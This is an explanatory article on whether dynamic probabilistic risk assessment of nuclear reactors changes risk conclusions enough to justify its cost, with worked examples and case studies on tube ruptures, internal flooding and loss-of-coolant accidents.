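# Does dynamic probabilistic risk assessment change risk conclusions enough to justify its cost?

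## Static and dynamic risk assessment, and what counts as a changed conclusion

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a structured way of estimating what can go wrong in a complex system, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Nuclear engineers rely on it because there have been too few serious reactor accidents to estimate their frequency by counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has defined risk by those three questions since the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick proposed them in 1981, according to its Q&A on PRA. The most common result of a reactor PRA is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year.

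Most PRAs consist of event trees and fault trees, which are diagrams of successes and failures whose branches and order the analyst fixes in advance. This is static PRA, also called conventional, classical or traditional PRA. Dynamic PRA explicitly models how a system and its failures develop over time, usually by running many computer simulations of the accident. A PRA that a plant keeps up to date as its equipment changes is called a "living" PRA, and it can still be entirely static.

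Specialists have argued since the 1980s about whether dynamic PRA is worth the trouble. Siu, a former researcher in the field who still supports it, describes the disagreement in *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft opinion paper for NRC staff. According to the paper, many developers think their approach is clearly superior and cannot see why colleagues will not even try it. The paper adds that those colleagues doubt the demonstrations they have seen, find dynamic PRA too complicated, and already have a large stock of static models, software, standards and trained people. Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, count at least eight dynamic methods or tools with published case studies, though regulators have so far made little use of the results. Nobody disputes that accidents unfold in time, but specialists disagree about whether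 modelling time explicitly changes conclusions or actions enough to justify the cost.

### A small static model

An event tree starts from an initiating event, something that disturbs the system, and branches on a series of yes-or-no questions about what happens next. The NRC's glossary of risk terms gives a small example in which a person jumps from an aeroplane. The main parachute opens or fails, and if it fails, the reserve opens or fails. Of the three paths, only the one in which both parachutes fail ends in a casualty.

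Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside electricity supply 0.05 times a year, or once in twenty years (all the numbers in this example are illustrative). Its cooling then depends on emergency diesel generators. If this emergency supply also fails, the core survives only if the crew restores outside power before the fuel overheats. Suppose the emergency supply fails with probability 0.0005, and the crew then fails to restore outside power in time with probability 0.1. These are called branch probabilities, and each is the chance of failure at one point in the event tree, given what happened before it.

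| Emergency power | Outside power back in time | End state | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core safe | about 0.05 |
| Fails | Yes | Core safe | 2.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fails | No | Core damage | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last figure is 0.05 × 0.0005 × 0.1, or one core-damage accident in 400,000 reactor-years. Without the 0.05, the product is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is the conditional core damage probability, or the chance of core damage once the outside supply is lost.

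The 0.0005 comes from a fault tree, a logic diagram that starts from a system's failure and works backwards to the combinations of component failures that cause it. Say the plant has two generators, A and B, which share one fuel supply, and either generator is enough alone. Emergency power fails if A and B both fail, or if the fuel supply fails. If each generator fails with probability 0.02 and the fuel supply with probability 0.0001, the probability of losing emergency power is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.0001 = 0.0005, ignoring the tiny chance that both generators and the fuel supply fail.

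The same tree yields the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures that are sufficient to cause the accident and include no unnecessary failure. The two for emergency power are the failure of generators A and B together and the failure of the fuel supply alone. The generator pair accounts for 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ of the core damage frequency and the fuel supply for 0.5 × 10⁻⁶. An engineer can see from this where to spend money, since a perfect fuel supply would remove a fifth of the risk and a perfect generator A would remove four-fifths. This list is much of the appeal of static PRA. Dang and colleagues write that analysts still find it hard to identify the important contributors in a dynamic PRA, partly because it lacks such outputs.

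### How static PRA handles time

The tree above does not represent time explicitly, but its inputs depend on it. Siu stresses that static PRAs do consider how accidents unfold, citing the growth and suppression of fires, human actions with a deadline, and the recovery of offsite power.

One device is the success criterion, which specifies the minimum equipment or action that counts as success in the model and the latest time for it. Examples are "one generator out of two" and "outside power back within seven hours". Analysts usually set a criterion by running a plant simulator, a physics code such as RELAP5 that computes temperatures, pressures and water levels during an accident. Another device is the mission time, which is how long equipment must keep running, often 24 hours. If a generator breaks down on average once in 1,200 hours of running, its chance of failing within a 24-hour mission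 is about 24/1,200, or 0.02.

A recovery action fails if the time the crew needs, *T*ᵣ, is longer than the time available, *T*ₐ, so the probability of the failure branch is P(*T*ᵣ > *T*ₐ). If restoration times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of three hours, and the core can last seven hours, the probability of failure is e^(−7/3), or 0.097, which appears in the tree as 0.1.

The weak point is the single value for *T*ₐ. Suppose the core lasts only four hours in half of these accidents and ten in the other half. The average is still seven hours, but the probability of failure is 0.26 in the short cases and 0.04 in the long ones. Those average 0.15, about 50% higher than the static figure. A cautious analyst who assumes four hours for every accident gets 0.26, which is far too high. Using a single value can therefore make the estimate too low or too high, depending on which value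 the analyst picks.

Static models treat every pipe break within a range as if it were the worst in that range, and they assume that a component that breaks down while running had failed at the moment it was needed. According to Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's guidance on using PRA to justify changes at a licensed plant, such approximations can make the risk estimate too high or too low.

Static PRA can correct some of this. If *T*ₐ varies in a known way, integrating over both times gives the right answer without a simulation. Analysts can also split one recovery question into several time windows. Siu shows an event tree with four windows for a boiling-water reactor that has lost outside power in a storm. Which window applies depends on the crew's early actions, such as whether it secured a long-term water supply for the emergency cooling or switched off unneeded equipment to spare the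 batteries. The four windows are still an approximation, because they leave out how much water was in the tank, exactly when the crew switched off the equipment, and whether there were enough people to do several jobs at once.

A dynamic model of the same problem can be simple. Siu describes one from 1986 for a plant with two diesel generators. In this model, each battery starts to drain only when its own generator fails, and work to repair the generators goes on alongside work to restore outside power. An engineer who knew the plant's electrical system but had little simulation experience built it without much difficulty. The expensive kind of dynamic PRA couples such logic to a full plant simulator, and most of the debate is about that kind.

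### How a dynamic event tree runs

A dynamic event tree is an event tree that a simulation generates as it goes along, so that branches can occur at different times. A controlling program starts, stops and copies runs of the plant simulator. The procedure goes like this:

1. The analyst puts the simulated plant in normal operation and triggers the initiating event. The simulator computes what follows, moment by moment.
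2. The run continues until it meets a branching condition that the analyst has defined: pressure reaches the point where a relief valve should open, a battery runs flat, the crew comes to a step in its procedure. The program saves the state of the plant and starts a new run for each possible outcome. Where the uncertain thing is a time, such as the moment when power returns, the analyst divides the range into intervals and each interval gets its own run.
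3. Each new run receives its parent's probability multiplied by the branch probability, which may itself come from an ordinary fault tree.
4. The program drops runs whose probability has fallen below a cutoff. It may also merge runs that have arrived at nearly the same plant state.
5. The remaining runs continue to an end point, which the program classifies. If the fuel passes a temperature limit, the run counts as core damage; if the plant stays stable for long enough, it counts as safe. The probabilities of the core-damage runs add up to the conditional core damage probability, and multiplying by the frequency of the initiating event gives the core damage frequency.

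The dynamic tree drops the success criterion. The static tree counts a generator that runs for five hours and then stops as a failure. In the dynamic tree those five hours affect the outcome, because the fuel gives off less heat the longer the reactor has been shut down, and because the battery starts to drain five hours later. Siu calls the static treatment a "game over" assumption. It can be good enough for designing a system, but it may discourage a plant from preparing contingency plans for such partial failures.

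Dropping runs is unavoidable because twenty two-way branching points produce over a million paths. But *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Parhizkar, 2022), a review of these methods, notes that cutoffs lead one early technique to underestimate the probability of failure. Even with a cutoff of 10⁻⁹, 10,000 discarded runs just below it add up to nearly 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the conditional core damage probability in the power-loss example. A careful analyst therefore reports the total discarded probability, which is the most by which the cutoff could have lowered the estimated probability of failure.

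The main alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, in which the analyst draws random failure times and other uncertain values, simulates one whole accident from them, and repeats. The share of runs that end in core damage is the estimate of its probability. Rare events require many runs. At a conditional probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, one run in 20,000 ends in core damage on average. Reducing the standard error to 10 per cent of the estimate takes about a hundred such runs, and therefore two million simulations. At an hour each, these would take more than two centuries on a single processor. Siu warns that crude sampling is unlikely to cover rare events adequately and recommends dynamic event trees or more selective sampling schemes instead. A dynamic event tree deliberately follows unlikely branches and assigns them their small probabilities, but it divides time coarsely. Some tools combine the two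 methods. According to Parhizkar, the German program MCDET draws a random set of values, builds a tree from them, and repeats with a new set.

### When the order of failures matters

A static fault tree records that two components failed, but usually not which failed first. For example, a standby pump may start only if a switch works. If the switch fails before the main pump, the standby pump never starts. If the main pump fails first, the switch starts the standby pump, and a later switch failure does no harm.

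Suppose the two failures are independent, have the same constant failure rate, and each have a probability of 0.01 during the mission. A static model gives the probability that both occur as 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The two orders are equally likely, so the harmful order has a probability of about 0.00005. With *n* such events there are *n*! equally likely orders. If only one order of four events is harmful, the static model overstates the probability of the accident by a factor of 4! = 24.

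That is a weaker case for dynamic PRA than it looks, because an analyst who knows that order matters can correct the result by dividing by two. The analyst could also use a dynamic fault tree, which has logic gates for sequence and needs no plant simulator.

Simulation becomes useful when the failures affect each other or when the time between them matters. Suppose the two failures cause harm only if they occur in the harmful order and within one hour of each other during a 24-hour mission. The probability falls to about 0.000004, some 25 times below the static figure. Suppose instead that there is no one-hour limit, but the first failure overloads the other component and multiplies its failure rate by ten. The harmful order then has a probability of about 0.0005, five times the static figure. Static PRA can represent this overload with a suitable branch probability if the analyst has anticipated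 it and knows its size. In a real plant, the size depends on temperatures and pressures at the time, and as Parhizkar observes, the order of events depends on those quantities as well as on cause and effect.

Siu compares two plants outside the United States that lost offsite power to high winds and also flooded during real storms. One apparently lost power well before the water arrived and shut down without much complication. The other lost power and flooded at roughly the same time, and the response required national resources. The reactors had very different designs, so the comparison is only suggestive, and Siu offers the effect of timing as a reasonable hypothesis.

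### Four levels of changed conclusion

A dynamic analysis nearly always gives a different number from a static one. Siu points out that, in principle, a dynamic model that shares the static model's basic assumptions should give comparable results. A large difference therefore means that some assumption has changed, and a useful comparison has to identify which one. The change may be in the treatment of time, or it may be new failure data or a better physics code, which the static PRA could also have used. The more detailed answer is not necessarily better, either. Siu cites an early analysis that combined a very simple model of plant physics with a model of the control-room crew. In some situations the simulated plant behaved differently from the plant described in the crew's procedures, because the procedures were based on more realistic physics.

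A genuine difference between static and dynamic results can matter at four levels. The most obvious is total risk, where the core damage frequency goes up or down. The second is the ranking of contributors, which engineers use to decide what to fix first. This ranking can change while the total hardly moves, if one accident turns out worse and another milder. The third is a decision against a numerical limit, where a proposal passes under one method and fails under the other. The fourth is a new design or procedure insight that plant staff could act on and that the static model had not revealed, such as an instruction that reaches the crew too late to help.

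A change that is large at one level may not matter at another. Four independent failures with a probability of 0.01 each have a joint probability of 10⁻⁸, and dividing that by 24 would not change a decision that depends on far larger numbers. Conversely, an insight about a procedure can be valuable even if the accident concerned adds little to the total risk. The findings that Dang and colleagues report from dynamic case studies concern success criteria, relative contributions to risk, human actions and emergency procedures, and physical outcomes such as hydrogen production. Most of these findings belong to the levels of ranking and insight. In their summary, they mention no case in which dynamic analysis changed a decision based on comparing risk with a limit.

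For decisions against a limit, the natural yardstick in the United States is Regulatory Guide 1.174. Its latest version is Revision 3, of January 2018, according to the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, a list of guides that the agency updated in February 2026. The guide applies when a plant's operator proposes a change to the basis on which the NRC licensed the plant, and it sorts proposals by how much they would add to the core damage frequency:

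| Increase per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the proposal |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers it without requiring a figure for the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show a total below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider it |

If the total appears to be well above 10⁻⁴, attention shifts to reducing it, even when the increase is very small. A parallel set of limits, ten times stricter, covers large early releases of radioactive material. The guide describes all these limits as indicative. The NRC reviews a result more intensively as it approaches a limit, and also considers safety margins and defence in depth, the principle that safety should not depend entirely on any single layer of protection.

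The power-loss example shows when refining the timing changes a conclusion. Suppose the operator wants longer maintenance periods for generator A, which would raise its failure probability from 0.02 to 0.03 and affect no other accident. The probability that emergency power fails then rises by 0.0002. With the static recovery figure of 0.097, the core damage frequency rises by 0.97 × 10⁻⁶, just inside the most lenient band. With the figure of 0.15, which allowed for the variation in available time, it rises by 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the operator must show that the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴. Had the proposal raised the failure probability only to 0.021, both increases would have been a tenth as large and the better model would not have changed the conclusion. The NRC likewise says in the guide that more detail in the model is typically necessary only when a result challenges a decision boundary.

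A PRA can also influence a decision through its insights, without any comparison to a limit. The NRC says that PRA findings about the importance of accidents involving a complete loss of alternating-current power prompted its 1988 rule requiring plants to withstand such a loss for a specified period. It later relaxed its combustible gas requirements for certain reactor types after PRAs showed that the existing requirements would not work in the accidents that mattered most. Those PRAs were static, but they show that insights can change regulations, and Siu complains that some developers of dynamic methods talk more about improving risk totals than about improving insights.

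A refinement is therefore worth buying when the value of improving a decision, multiplied by the probability that the refinement will improve it, exceeds the refinement's cost. An analysis that costs $500,000 and has one chance in ten of improving a decision by $20 million returns $2 million on average. With one chance in a hundred, it returns $200,000 on average, which is less than it cost. Nobody knows that chance beforehand, but rerunning the static model with its timing assumptions pushed to their plausible extremes is an inexpensive way to narrow it. If the decision stays the same at every extreme, treating those assumptions more accurately will not change it. This check does not cover accidents that the static model leaves out, where a simulation might still find something.

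## Accidents that depend on operators: a steam generator tube rupture and an internal flood

A static model may miss or misjudge accidents that depend on operators, because its event tree usually treats an action by the crew like a pump that either works or fails. A real crew can also act late, follow the wrong procedure, recover from its own mistake or switch off equipment that the reactor needs. Researchers have compared static and dynamic PRA on two such accidents, a broken tube in a steam generator and a flood inside a reactor building. Most of the dynamic estimates were lower than the static ones, by factors of up to 300, but timing explains very little of the difference.

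### What the crew must do after a tube rupture

In a pressurised-water reactor, hot water from the core flows through thin tubes in each steam generator and boils a separate supply of water into steam for the turbine. The reactor water is at much higher pressure, so if a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam side and can escape through relief valves into the open air, bypassing the containment building. High-pressure injection pumps replace the lost water, but they also keep up the pressure that drives the leak.

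The crew has to work out which generator is leaking, isolate it, cool the reactor with the intact generators, and lower the reactor's pressure to that of the leaking generator so that the flow stops. One plant's procedure for this, *E-3 Steam Generator Tube Rupture*, is 42 pages long and lists high radiation readings among the signs that identify the leaking generator. *Application of Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assessment Approach for Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis* (Lee, Kim and Heo, 2017) describes a real rupture at a Korean plant 17 hours after the reactor shut down. The crew isolated the leaking generator 13 minutes after the first sign of trouble and stopped the injection pump after 41 minutes. The pressures were equal after 86 minutes.

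If the steam generators also lose their feedwater, they run dry and stop removing heat. The crew can then fall back on "bleed and feed" cooling, opening relief valves to let hot reactor water out and injecting cold water to replace it.

Stopping the injection pump after 41 minutes was part of the response, but stopping it too early could have left the core without enough water. Specialists call a harmful action like this an error of commission, as opposed to a failure to do something necessary. Errors of commission were a prime contributor to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators turned off injection that the core needed. Yet PRAs rarely identify situations where crews might make these errors, according to Acosta and Siu (1993), in *Dynamic event trees in accident sequence analysis*. An analyst who doesn't know what the crew sees and believes at that moment will find it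 hard to justify giving the error more than a negligible probability.

### Simulating the crew

Acosta and Siu (who later wrote *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*) built a dynamic event tree that includes the crew's state of mind as well as the state of the plant. They described the crew by three variables:

- **Diagnosis** is what the crew thinks is happening. It may believe that the plant is running normally, that something unidentified is wrong, that a tube has ruptured, or that the reactor has a small leak elsewhere, which looks similar.
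- **Plans** are the procedure and the step that the crew is working on, out of four emergency procedures with 84 steps between them.
- **Quality** is how well the crew can work, given its stress, workload and coordination. Acosta and Siu defined this variable but did not vary it in their demonstration.

The program advances in 30-second steps. In each step, a simple physics model updates the state of the plant, and the program then branches on the equipment, the diagnosis and the plan. Equipment can fail only when the crew or an automatic signal calls on it. The crew can skip a step in a procedure, linger on it or, rarely, switch to a procedure that the current step does not call for.

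Acosta and Siu had no accepted data for these crew probabilities. They studied the procedures, consulted a training instructor and a human-reliability analyst, and described the likelihood of each change in words before converting it to a number. "Unlikely" became 0.3, "very unlikely" 0.1 and "very very unlikely" 0.01. They also allowed for people's tendency to cling to an initial diagnosis despite contrary evidence.

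With emergency feedwater already out of action, there are 128 possible equipment states, 324 planning states and 2,304 diagnosis states, which combine into about 96 million possible plant states at every step. But Acosta and Siu represented the whole problem with roughly 200 scenarios. Much of the reduction came from assuming that equipment does not fail while running, that nearly all instruments work, and that crews mostly follow procedures. The program also applied a probability cutoff and merged scenarios with identical equipment and crew states whose reactor pressures and temperatures were within 5 psi and 5°F of each other. The longer runs took about half an hour on a personal computer of the time, but its memory was too small for the full tree, so Acosta and Siu had to split the main analysis into four runs.

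### Seabrook and Sequoyah

Acosta and Siu compared their results with static PRAs of two American plants, Seabrook and Sequoyah. The probabilities below are per tube rupture. The Sequoyah figures include credit for later recovery actions, without which they would be 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻².

| Outcome | Dynamic model | Seabrook | Sequoyah, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed-and-feed cooling fails | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
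| Leaking generator overfills and releases radioactive water | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻² | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

The dynamic figure for failed bleed-and-feed cooling is 46 times lower than Seabrook's and 88 times lower than Sequoyah's. For overfilling, it is 12 times lower than Seabrook's but 27 times higher than Sequoyah's. The two static PRAs' overfilling figures differ by a factor of more than 300, so the analysts' other assumptions can matter more than the choice between static and dynamic methods.

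Acosta and Siu considered a direct comparison with the two PRAs difficult. Their model covers only the early part of the accident and leaves out support systems such as electric power, which both PRAs include. The crew probabilities are uncertain. The outcomes being compared also differ somewhat. The Sequoyah analysts gave no credit for bleed-and-feed cooling, so their figure is the chance of losing emergency feedwater. They also assumed that overfilling leads to core damage, while the Seabrook analysts did not. The physics model also underestimates the pressure in the leaking generator and therefore how often its relief valves have to open.

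The low bleed-and-feed figure of 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ is also hard to trust because Acosta and Siu ended any scenario in which the control room's safety display showed a serious warning. They did not have the procedures a crew would use after that point, so the figure leaves out any failures that would have followed. In the run with failed emergency feedwater, a tenth of the total probability ended at a red warning for loss of cooling through the steam generators, and only about 0.1% ended with the intact generators dry.

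Acosta and Siu attribute the lower estimates mainly to recovery actions that the procedures prescribe but conventional analyses may omit. The role of timing is unclear because the paper's results table lists the main bleed-and-feed failure as a relief valve that does not open, while the text describes a crew that starts too late. But Acosta and Siu also report that some partial sequences were more likely than in the conventional analyses.

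### Links the static trees left out

The simulation was more informative about how failures affect each other. If the crew fails to lower the reactor's pressure, water keeps flowing into the leaking generator and may force a relief valve open. If the crew isolates the leaking generator badly, the reactor also becomes harder to cool and depressurise. Acosta and Siu mention a real rupture at the Ginna plant in New York State, where faulty isolation is thought to have delayed depressurisation. Both static PRAs included only the first effect, because their event trees put pressure control before the integrity of the generator. The simulation can represent both effects as the accident develops.

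A failed radiation alarm linked several later failures. The simulated crew cooled and depressurised the reactor in 99% of cases with the alarm working and 91% with it broken. When emergency feedwater had failed too, losing the alarm cut the success rate from 89% to 72%. The crew also turned off high-pressure injection in about 10% of cases in that run, although two-thirds of those still ended in a successful cooldown. The alarm therefore affects both the availability of injection and the integrity of the leaking generator. Neither static PRA included the alarm, so neither captured this connection.

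This is a good argument for including the alarm, but less clearly an argument for dynamic PRA. An analyst who thought of the alarm could add it to a static tree and make the later branch probabilities depend on it. Acosta and Siu also supplied the probabilities that make a crew without the alarm more likely to misdiagnose the accident, and the simulation only calculated the consequences. Some of these consequences depend on doubtful inputs. For example, the chance of a red warning about cooling fell slightly when the alarm failed, because Acosta and Siu had assumed that a crew without the alarm would follow its procedures more carefully. They admit that this is arguable, since the crew might not notice that the alarm was broken.

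Acosta and Siu also found gaps in the procedures. A crew that missed certain cues and followed the text literally could stay in the wrong procedure until the steam generators ran dry, unless the safety display warned it. They suggested adding backup checks of the key symptoms and more points where the crew is told to switch procedures. Plant staff can act on this advice whether or not the probabilities are right. But Acosta and Siu describe such findings as a by-product of modelling the procedures, and someone reading the procedures closely might have found the same gaps. In principle, the dynamic tree can also show whether an extra check prevents enough errors to justify the time it takes.

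### The Korean rupture

Lee and colleagues did a precursor analysis of the Korean event, which estimates how close a real incident came to core damage. Their dynamic event tree gave a conditional core damage probability of 1.76 × 10⁻⁴. An earlier static analysis of the same event gave 2.26 × 10⁻³, about 13 times as high. Both figures are far above 10⁻⁶, the threshold for counting an event as a precursor.

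They also report that the event moves from red to white on the NRC's colour scale, which would mean the dynamic result changed its classification, but this is doubtful. In the NRC's scale for inspection findings, white covers increases in core damage frequency between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per year, and red starts at 10⁻⁴. If the same cutoffs applied to conditional probabilities, both results would be red.

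The fall in the estimate does not appear to come from timing. Lee and colleagues varied when the crew carried out six actions and found that no timing within the range tested led to core damage unless the crew omitted an action. The two analyses differ in other ways that could easily account for a factor of 13. The dynamic model leaves out failures of the safety systems, which lowers its result, and the static model gives no credit for the crew's successful actions, which raises its result. The static model is also an adapted model of a plant at full power, whereas the dynamic analysis simulated a reactor that had already shut down.

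Lee and colleagues also simulated only a small share of the possible sequences. They divided the possible times for each action into seven intervals, and six such actions allow more than 100,000 combinations. They simulated 30 sequences and added up the probabilities of the 18 that ended in core damage. They assumed that the 30 sequences represented all the possibilities. If other combinations also lead to core damage, the total is too low.

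### A flood with two and a half hours to stop it

The German nuclear safety organisation GRS made a cleaner comparison by starting from an existing static PRA and giving the dynamic model the same failure probabilities for individual components and actions. *Dynamic and Classic PSA Plant Model Comparison for a Plant Internal Flooding* (Berchtold and Eraerds, 2023) gives preliminary results, and the German report *Vergleichende Bewertung unterschiedlicher Methoden und Codes für eine PSA der Stufe 1* (Berchtold, Eraerds and colleagues, 2024) gives the final ones.

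In the scenario, a fire-water pipe breaks in the annulus, the ring-shaped space around the containment of a pressurised-water reactor. Water pours in at about 500 cubic metres an hour. After roughly two and a half hours, it reaches 1,274 cubic metres and submerges the pumps that the plant needs to remove heat after a shutdown. To prevent this, control-room staff must receive a signal and diagnose the leak, and then a plant operator and two firefighters must close a valve outside the building.

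The static event tree has one branch point for each of these tasks (detection, diagnosis and valve closure) and treats failure at any of them as a flooded annulus. Berchtold and colleagues ran the static model in two widely used programs, RiskSpectrum and SAPHIRE, and both gave a flooding probability of 1.70 × 10⁻³ per pipe break. Because the analysts had copied the model from one program to the other with a conversion tool, the agreement shows that the programs do the same arithmetic but is not independent support for the model.

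For the dynamic analysis, GRS used its program MCDET with a module that simulates the actions of a crew. The result was 5.67 × 10⁻⁶, or 300 times lower. The breakdown shows where the difference arises:

| Course of the accident | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and first diagnosis succeed, but the annulus still floods | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| First diagnosis fails | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
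| Both early signals fail | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 1.70 × 10⁻³ | 5.67 × 10⁻⁶ |

Nearly all of the static estimate comes from cases where the first diagnosis is wrong. The dynamic model includes two chances to recover that the static tree lacks. If the control room crew misdiagnoses the leak, they send two operators to the annulus, and these operators see the water and report it about half an hour later. If both early signals fail, the rising water disables a ventilation system after 75 to 80 minutes and sets off another alarm.

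If these recoveries always worked and time were unlimited, the flooding probability would be about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. The time limit raises it by 3%, to 5.67 × 10⁻⁶, so the whole reduction comes from the added detail.

Simple addition shows that there is usually enough time to recover. The first signal takes a minute, the failed diagnosis about an hour, the visit to the annulus half an hour and closing the valve at most 20 minutes. The total is less than two hours, and two and a half are available. The main exception is when the sump sensors that provide the first signal are broken, which has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The next signal comes about an hour later, and if the crew then gets the diagnosis wrong, it will almost certainly run out of time. The probability of this combination is 1.7 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Adding it to 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ gives 5.67 × 10⁻⁶, the same as the simulation result.

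Berchtold and Eraerds argue that the extra steps do not fit into the static model. Since the operators in the annulus always recognise the leak, a static tree would treat every failed diagnosis as recovered, making the question about diagnosis pointless. In a later paper, *Dynamic Modelling of A Nuclear Power Plant Internal Flooding Scenario* (2024), they accept that analysts could add static branches for the delays, but only after analysing the effects of time, typically with a dynamic model. The hand calculation above suggests that a timeline would have been enough in this case, though the right shortcut is easier to find when the answer is known.

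The result also depends heavily on assuming that the operators in the annulus never miss the leak. If they missed it one time in a hundred, and nobody else noticed, the flooding probability would rise to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, four times the dynamic estimate.

### Where timing did matter in the flood

In the simulation, some successful responses came close to being too late. If the pumps flooded at 1,250 cubic metres instead of 1,274, a difference of about three minutes, a correct diagnosis followed by a late closure of the valve would become more than 200 times as likely. Because that probability starts at only 4.7 × 10⁻⁹, the total would rise by less than a fifth. But at 1,000 cubic metres it would reach 10⁻⁴, many times the present total. Engineers call such a steep change a cliff edge, and it shows how accurately they need to know the height of the pumps and the rate of the leak. The static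 model does not show the cliff edge because it only distinguishes between closing the valve in time and failing to do so.

Bad weather had a similar effect. Berchtold and colleagues assumed that ice, rain or strong wind would cut walking speed from 1.2 metres a second to between 0.1 and 0.5, so that firefighters could need over an hour to reach the valve. They also assumed that the control room would allow for this by halving its diagnosis time, which would lead to more errors. The flooding probability rose to 5.32 × 10⁻³ in the static model and 2.73 × 10⁻⁵ in the dynamic one. The static model was not conservative when the signal and the first diagnosis both succeeded. In that case the dynamic estimate was about 10% higher, because crews sometimes closed the valve too late.

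Neither effect would likely change a decision about the plant's total risk. The vulnerable pipe sections total less than ten metres, and GRS expects breaks there to be so rare that it did not estimate their frequency. In the static model, a break leads to core damage with a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Even with one break every 10,000 years (an illustrative figure), the core damage frequency from this accident would be only 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ per year, far below the NRC's most lenient band for proposed changes. However, the two models rank the contributors to this accident's risk differently. In the static model, almost all of the risk comes from the diagnosis, while in the dynamic model 97% comes from failing to close the valves at all. A plant that relied on the static ranking might spend money on better diagnosis when the valves need more attention.

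### Could a careful human reliability analysis have found the same?

Human reliability analysis is the part of a PRA that estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. Analysts already study procedures and training, and use physics codes to estimate how much time the crew has. Acosta and Siu write that a dynamic analysis involves much the same tasks, but requires the analyst to state explicitly what the crew believes and does at each point.

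A careful analyst could have found most of what these studies found. Finding the recoveries in the flood required a timeline and someone to ask what the crew would do after a wrong diagnosis, while finding the broken alarm required a list of the instruments that the diagnosis depends on. Watching real crews can also expose weak procedures. In *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011), several teams predicted how crews would perform nine actions after a tube rupture, and the researchers compared the predictions with how real crews performed in a simulated control room in Norway. Bye and colleagues discuss problems with procedures, including steps whose literal meaning conflicted with their intention and crews following the text word for word. These problems resemble the trap that Acosta and Siu found on paper.

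Many analyses are less careful than this. Taylor (2014), in *Improving Scenario Analysis for HRA*, reports that predictions in this research programme varied partly because some methods were weak at analysing how the accident would unfold. Analysts had trouble predicting what the crew would face, how it would respond and where it would make mistakes. Building a dynamic model requires analysts to work through those questions, which may be more useful than the resulting probability.

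Errors of commission are harder to handle without simulation, because the same action can be correct at one moment and dangerous at another. A static tree can divide the accident into time windows, but the number of windows grows quickly when the crew's beliefs, the alarms and the water levels all affect whether the crew should stop a pump. A dynamic model tracks these conditions, but someone must still supply the probability that the crew will stop the pump under them, which is one reason crew models are hard to review. Acosta and Siu acknowledge that their method has no causal theory of operator behavior and cannot guarantee that an analysis will include errors nobody has thought of.

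Acosta and Siu and the GRS analysts all propose using dynamic analysis to supplement static PRA, not replace it. Acosta and Siu suggest using dynamic trees to provide better estimates of the time available and the time a crew needs, along with branch probabilities for selected accidents. Berchtold and colleagues recommend transferring dynamic results into static models for certain applications. In the flood, that would mean adding a branch for the recovery after a wrong diagnosis and another for the sump sensors. The plant could then keep using its static model.

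## Loss-of-coolant accidents: a fivefold difference and a changed ranking

In the flood study, almost all of the gap between the static and dynamic estimates came from recoveries that the static tree left out. A broken reactor pipe is a better test of timing, because the physics of the plant determines how long the crew has to act and which pumps can help. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland compared the two methods on a medium-sized break, using a model of Zion, a closed American plant. Their dynamic estimate was a fifth of the static one, even though they had used dynamic simulations to build the static tree.

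### Why a medium-sized break is difficult

When a pipe carrying reactor water breaks in a pressurised-water reactor, high-pressure pumps replace the lost water. *Integrated Deterministic and Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Karanki, 2020) describes what follows at Zion. When the pressure falls to 40 bar, tanks called accumulators discharge into the reactor, and at 15 bar the low-pressure pumps can inject water. All the pumps draw on one storage tank. When it runs low, the crew must switch them to the water that has collected at the bottom of the containment building, a step called recirculation. If the high-pressure pumps fail, the crew must also cool the reactor quickly through the steam generators to lower the pressure enough for the low-pressure pumps to work.

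The size of the break has two opposite effects. A large break loses water faster, but it also lowers the pressure sooner, so the low-pressure pumps can start earlier. After a small break, the pressure stays too high for those pumps. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *Assessing safety margins in Medium Loss of Coolant Accidents using dynamic-probabilistic modelling*, a 2016 summary of the Zion work, these effects are strong for breaks between 2 and 8 inches across.

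Static analyses usually treat every break in a size range as the worst one in that range. This shortcut is easy to apply if larger breaks are always worse, but sometimes they aren't. Redondo-Valero, Queral and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of MBLOCA and LBLOCA success criteria in VVER-1000/V320 reactors*, ran about a hundred simulations of breaks in a Russian-designed reactor. With one high-pressure pump working and no low-pressure pumps, a 25-inch break required two accumulators, while a 30-inch break required only one.

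### One inch and a factor of ten

A static event tree for Zion has about seven paths and uses a single break size to represent all breaks from 2 to 8 inches. The Paul Scherrer Institute reports that choosing 6 inches instead of 7 changed the estimated core damage frequency by an order of magnitude. Karanki, Kim and Dang (2015) conclude in *A dynamic event tree informed approach to probabilistic accident sequence modeling* that the estimate can be very sensitive to the many assumptions analysts make at this stage.

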